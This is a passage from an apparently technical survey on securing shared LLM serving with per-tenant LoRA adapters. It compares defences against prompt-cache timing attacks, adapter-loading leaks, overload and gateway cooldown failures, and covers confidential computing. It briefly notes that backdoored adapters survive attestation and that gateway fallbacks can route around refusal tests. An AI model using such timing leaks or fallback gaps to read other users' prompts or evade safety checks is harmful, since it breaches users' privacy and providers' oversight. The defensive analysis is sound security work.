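Mirage keeps sharing the cache but delays some answers. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive prefix. By default, it answers the first at normal speed. If the user quickly tries another, Mirage delays the whole answer so that cached and uncached text seem equally slow, and the GPU does other work in the meantime. In Yan and Zhang's tests, this reduced the success rate of all three attacks to 0.4% or less. The median wait was within 1.5% of an undefended server's for public text, but rose from about 150 to 418 milliseconds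 for a sensitive prefix under attack.

Mirage needs a reliable list of sensitive prefixes, although a provider can treat a whole service as sensitive. An attacker with many verified accounts would presumably get one undelayed attempt with each one. The delays don't hide a cached-token count or a lower price for cached text, so the provider would have to hide those separately.

| Defence | What it protects | Measured cost | What it assumes |
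|---|---|---|---|
| Full partitioning | All cached text, from every other tenant | First token 2–39% slower in one study, about 45% in another | Every lookup has the correct tenant |
| Secret salt per tenant | The same | About 45% slower; much less, by estimate, if the salt starts after shared text | The secret stays secret, and the gateway sets the salt |
| Selective sharing (SafeKV) | Text that it recognises as private | Up to 41% less delay than full isolation | Its classifiers recognise private text |
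| CacheSolidarity | Text beyond a prefix that several users have shared | Within 5–10% of full sharing | One correct guess is an acceptable leak |
| Mirage | Timing, after the first attempt | 1.5% or less for public text; 150 to 418 milliseconds under attack | The API reveals cache use only through timing |

All these overheads were measured in services where everybody used the same model. When each tenant has its own ordinary adapter, tenants can't correctly reuse one another's cached results anyway, so a salt adds almost no overhead. The provider should therefore salt every tenant's cache by default. Weaker defences with less overhead are worth considering only for tenants that share an adapter or use the plain base model, and only for text that isn't sensitive.

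### Can loading delays reveal who is active?

A server responds sooner when the requested adapter is already on the GPU than when it has to fetch it, so in principle the delay could reveal whether somebody used the adapter recently. There seems to be no published test of this leak, but it can be inferred from loading times, which are long enough to make it plausible. Ni and colleagues measured a median cold-start delay of 68 milliseconds for S-LoRA, more than half the time difference that Addagada measured for a cached prefix. In *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, the slowest 1% of loads took at least 8.2 seconds. Users may not notice such loads, though, because the image service can fetch an adapter while doing other work.

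An attacker's access would determine what the attacker could learn. If tenant 1 could request tenant 2's adapter by name, a fast response would suggest that tenant 2 had been active. A gateway that chooses the adapter from the tenant's verified identity prevents this. Two tenants with the same adapter could still detect each other's activity, because requests from either tenant keep the adapter loaded.

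A tenant with a private adapter could notice only that the server had evicted that adapter. This shows that other tenants were busy but not which ones, unless only two tenants share the server.

A provider can measure the leak by having tenant 1 send occasional requests while tenant 2 alternates between idle and busy periods, then checking whether it can tell from tenant 1's delays when tenant 2 was busy. Keeping a sensitive tenant's adapter permanently on the GPU removes the signal but takes up memory. Loading adapters in advance helps less. Ni and colleagues' forecasts cut the median cold-start delay to 22 milliseconds, but a forecast based on recent traffic still reflects who has been active.

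### Slowdowns and failures that spread

One tenant can harm another without learning anything about it, for example by using so many adapters that they no longer fit on the GPU, which can cause the collapse in service described earlier. *ServerlessLoRA* (2025) also reports that loading adapters while the model is answering requests greatly lengthens the wait for the first token. CLIMB, the queueing system that Zhang and colleagues built for this problem, kept priority requests to about 0.13 seconds inside the engine. Most of the remaining wait was in the queue outside, so a provider that monitors only the engine would miss it. A limit on requests per minute doesn't prevent this overload, because a tenant can send a few requests to each of many adapters. The provider should also limit each tenant's adapter slots and reserve some for tenants that need reliable service.

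Gateways can spread failures too. In *Cooldown Landmines*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that distributes requests among several model servers. When a server returns certain errors, LiteLLM stops using it for 5 seconds by default. If the server has really failed, this cooldown keeps other tenants from running into the same failure. But LiteLLM applied it to every tenant even when one tenant's traffic had caused the error.

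In one experiment, tenant 1 sent 14 requests, within its own limit of 15 a minute. The two main servers could accept only 12 a minute between them, so the gateway put them on cooldown and rerouted tenant 2's requests from the United States to Europe. In another experiment, the servers had recovered and answered direct requests, but the gateway kept refusing tenant 2's requests until the cooldown ended. Even requests that the gateway had rejected for exceeding a tenant's quota could trigger a cooldown, although they never reached a server.

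Gao and colleagues fixed this in two ways. The gateway no longer counts its own quota rejections as server failures, and a "too many requests" error from a server starts a cooldown only for the tenant that triggered it. Other errors still start a cooldown for every tenant. In tests after the servers had recovered, separate cooldowns reduced tenant 2's requests sent to a fallback from 54 of 60 to none. However, when a server really is at its limit, each tenant's cooldown starts only after its own attempt fails, so there are more failed attempts overall.

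This becomes a safety problem if the fallback server has a different base model or lacks the tenant's adapter, because the refusal tests didn't cover that combination. The gateway should therefore fall back only to combinations that the registry lists as approved for that tenant. If requests to a guard model also pass through the gateway, one tenant's traffic could put the guard on cooldown for every tenant.

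### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing uses protected hardware to hide adapters and prompts from the cloud operator. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report of the running software, which a customer can check before sending anything secret.

In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, the adapter's owner and the user check the report separately. The owner then releases the key that decrypts the adapter, and the user sends the prompt. The service checks the adapter, the base model and the tokenizer in protected memory and loads them from there, so nobody can swap a file between the check and its use. The verifier did not release the key after an automatic update changed just three entries in the machine's startup menu.

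The protection added about a quarter of a second per request. Running the model on an ordinary processor caused a larger slowdown, with an 8-billion-weight model producing 2 tokens per second. A GPU with confidential computing turned on produced 72 tokens per second, but that test measured only generation speed, not the full exchange of secrets. Giving each adapter its own protected virtual machine also loses most of the savings from sharing a base model. The researchers acknowledge that timing and other side channels remain.

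None of this makes an adapter safe. The protected service gave exactly the same answers as the same software without the extra protocol in all 400 dialogue tests for each model. It preserved the adapter's behaviour, as intended, but it would also preserve a backdoor.

Attestation can still help with the conflict between secrecy and screening. A provider could run its refusal tests on the encrypted adapter inside the protected service and record the adapter's digest with the results. In production, the attested software would load only adapters with an approved digest. The provider could then enforce its tests without seeing the weights, but its staff couldn't inspect them, and the owner would have to agree to the tests. The paper doesn't test this arrangement.

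### Which cloud controls transfer

Most established cloud controls work for adapters with some changes. They restrict who can use a file, where it runs and how many resources it uses, and they detect whether somebody has altered it. They can't detect what an adapter has learned, because that shows only when the model answers requests. Two adapters with the same size, owner and permissions can answer very differently.

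| Control | What transfers directly | What needs to change | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (giving each user and program only the access it needs) | Limits on who can write to storage, load adapters or call tools | Permission to use an adapter must depend on the tenant in the current session, not only on the account | Harmful answers from an adapter that the tenant is allowed to use |
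| Partitioning | Separate processes, storage and networks | Cache keys need the adapter's digest and a secret salt for each tenant; separate GPUs may also need separate memory controllers | Harm to the adapter's own users, inside its partition |
| Quotas | Limits on requests and tokens | Limits must also cover adapter slots and cache memory, and one tenant's quota errors must not block others | A harmful answer that uses no more resources than a harmless one |
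| Signing | Proof of who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since | The signed record must also cover the configuration, the base model and the server settings used in testing | A backdoor that was there when the owner signed |
| Attestation | Proof of which software is running | The report must cover the adapter and base model as loaded, and batches need separate keys and caches for each tenant | Unsafe behaviour in exactly the weights that everybody approved |
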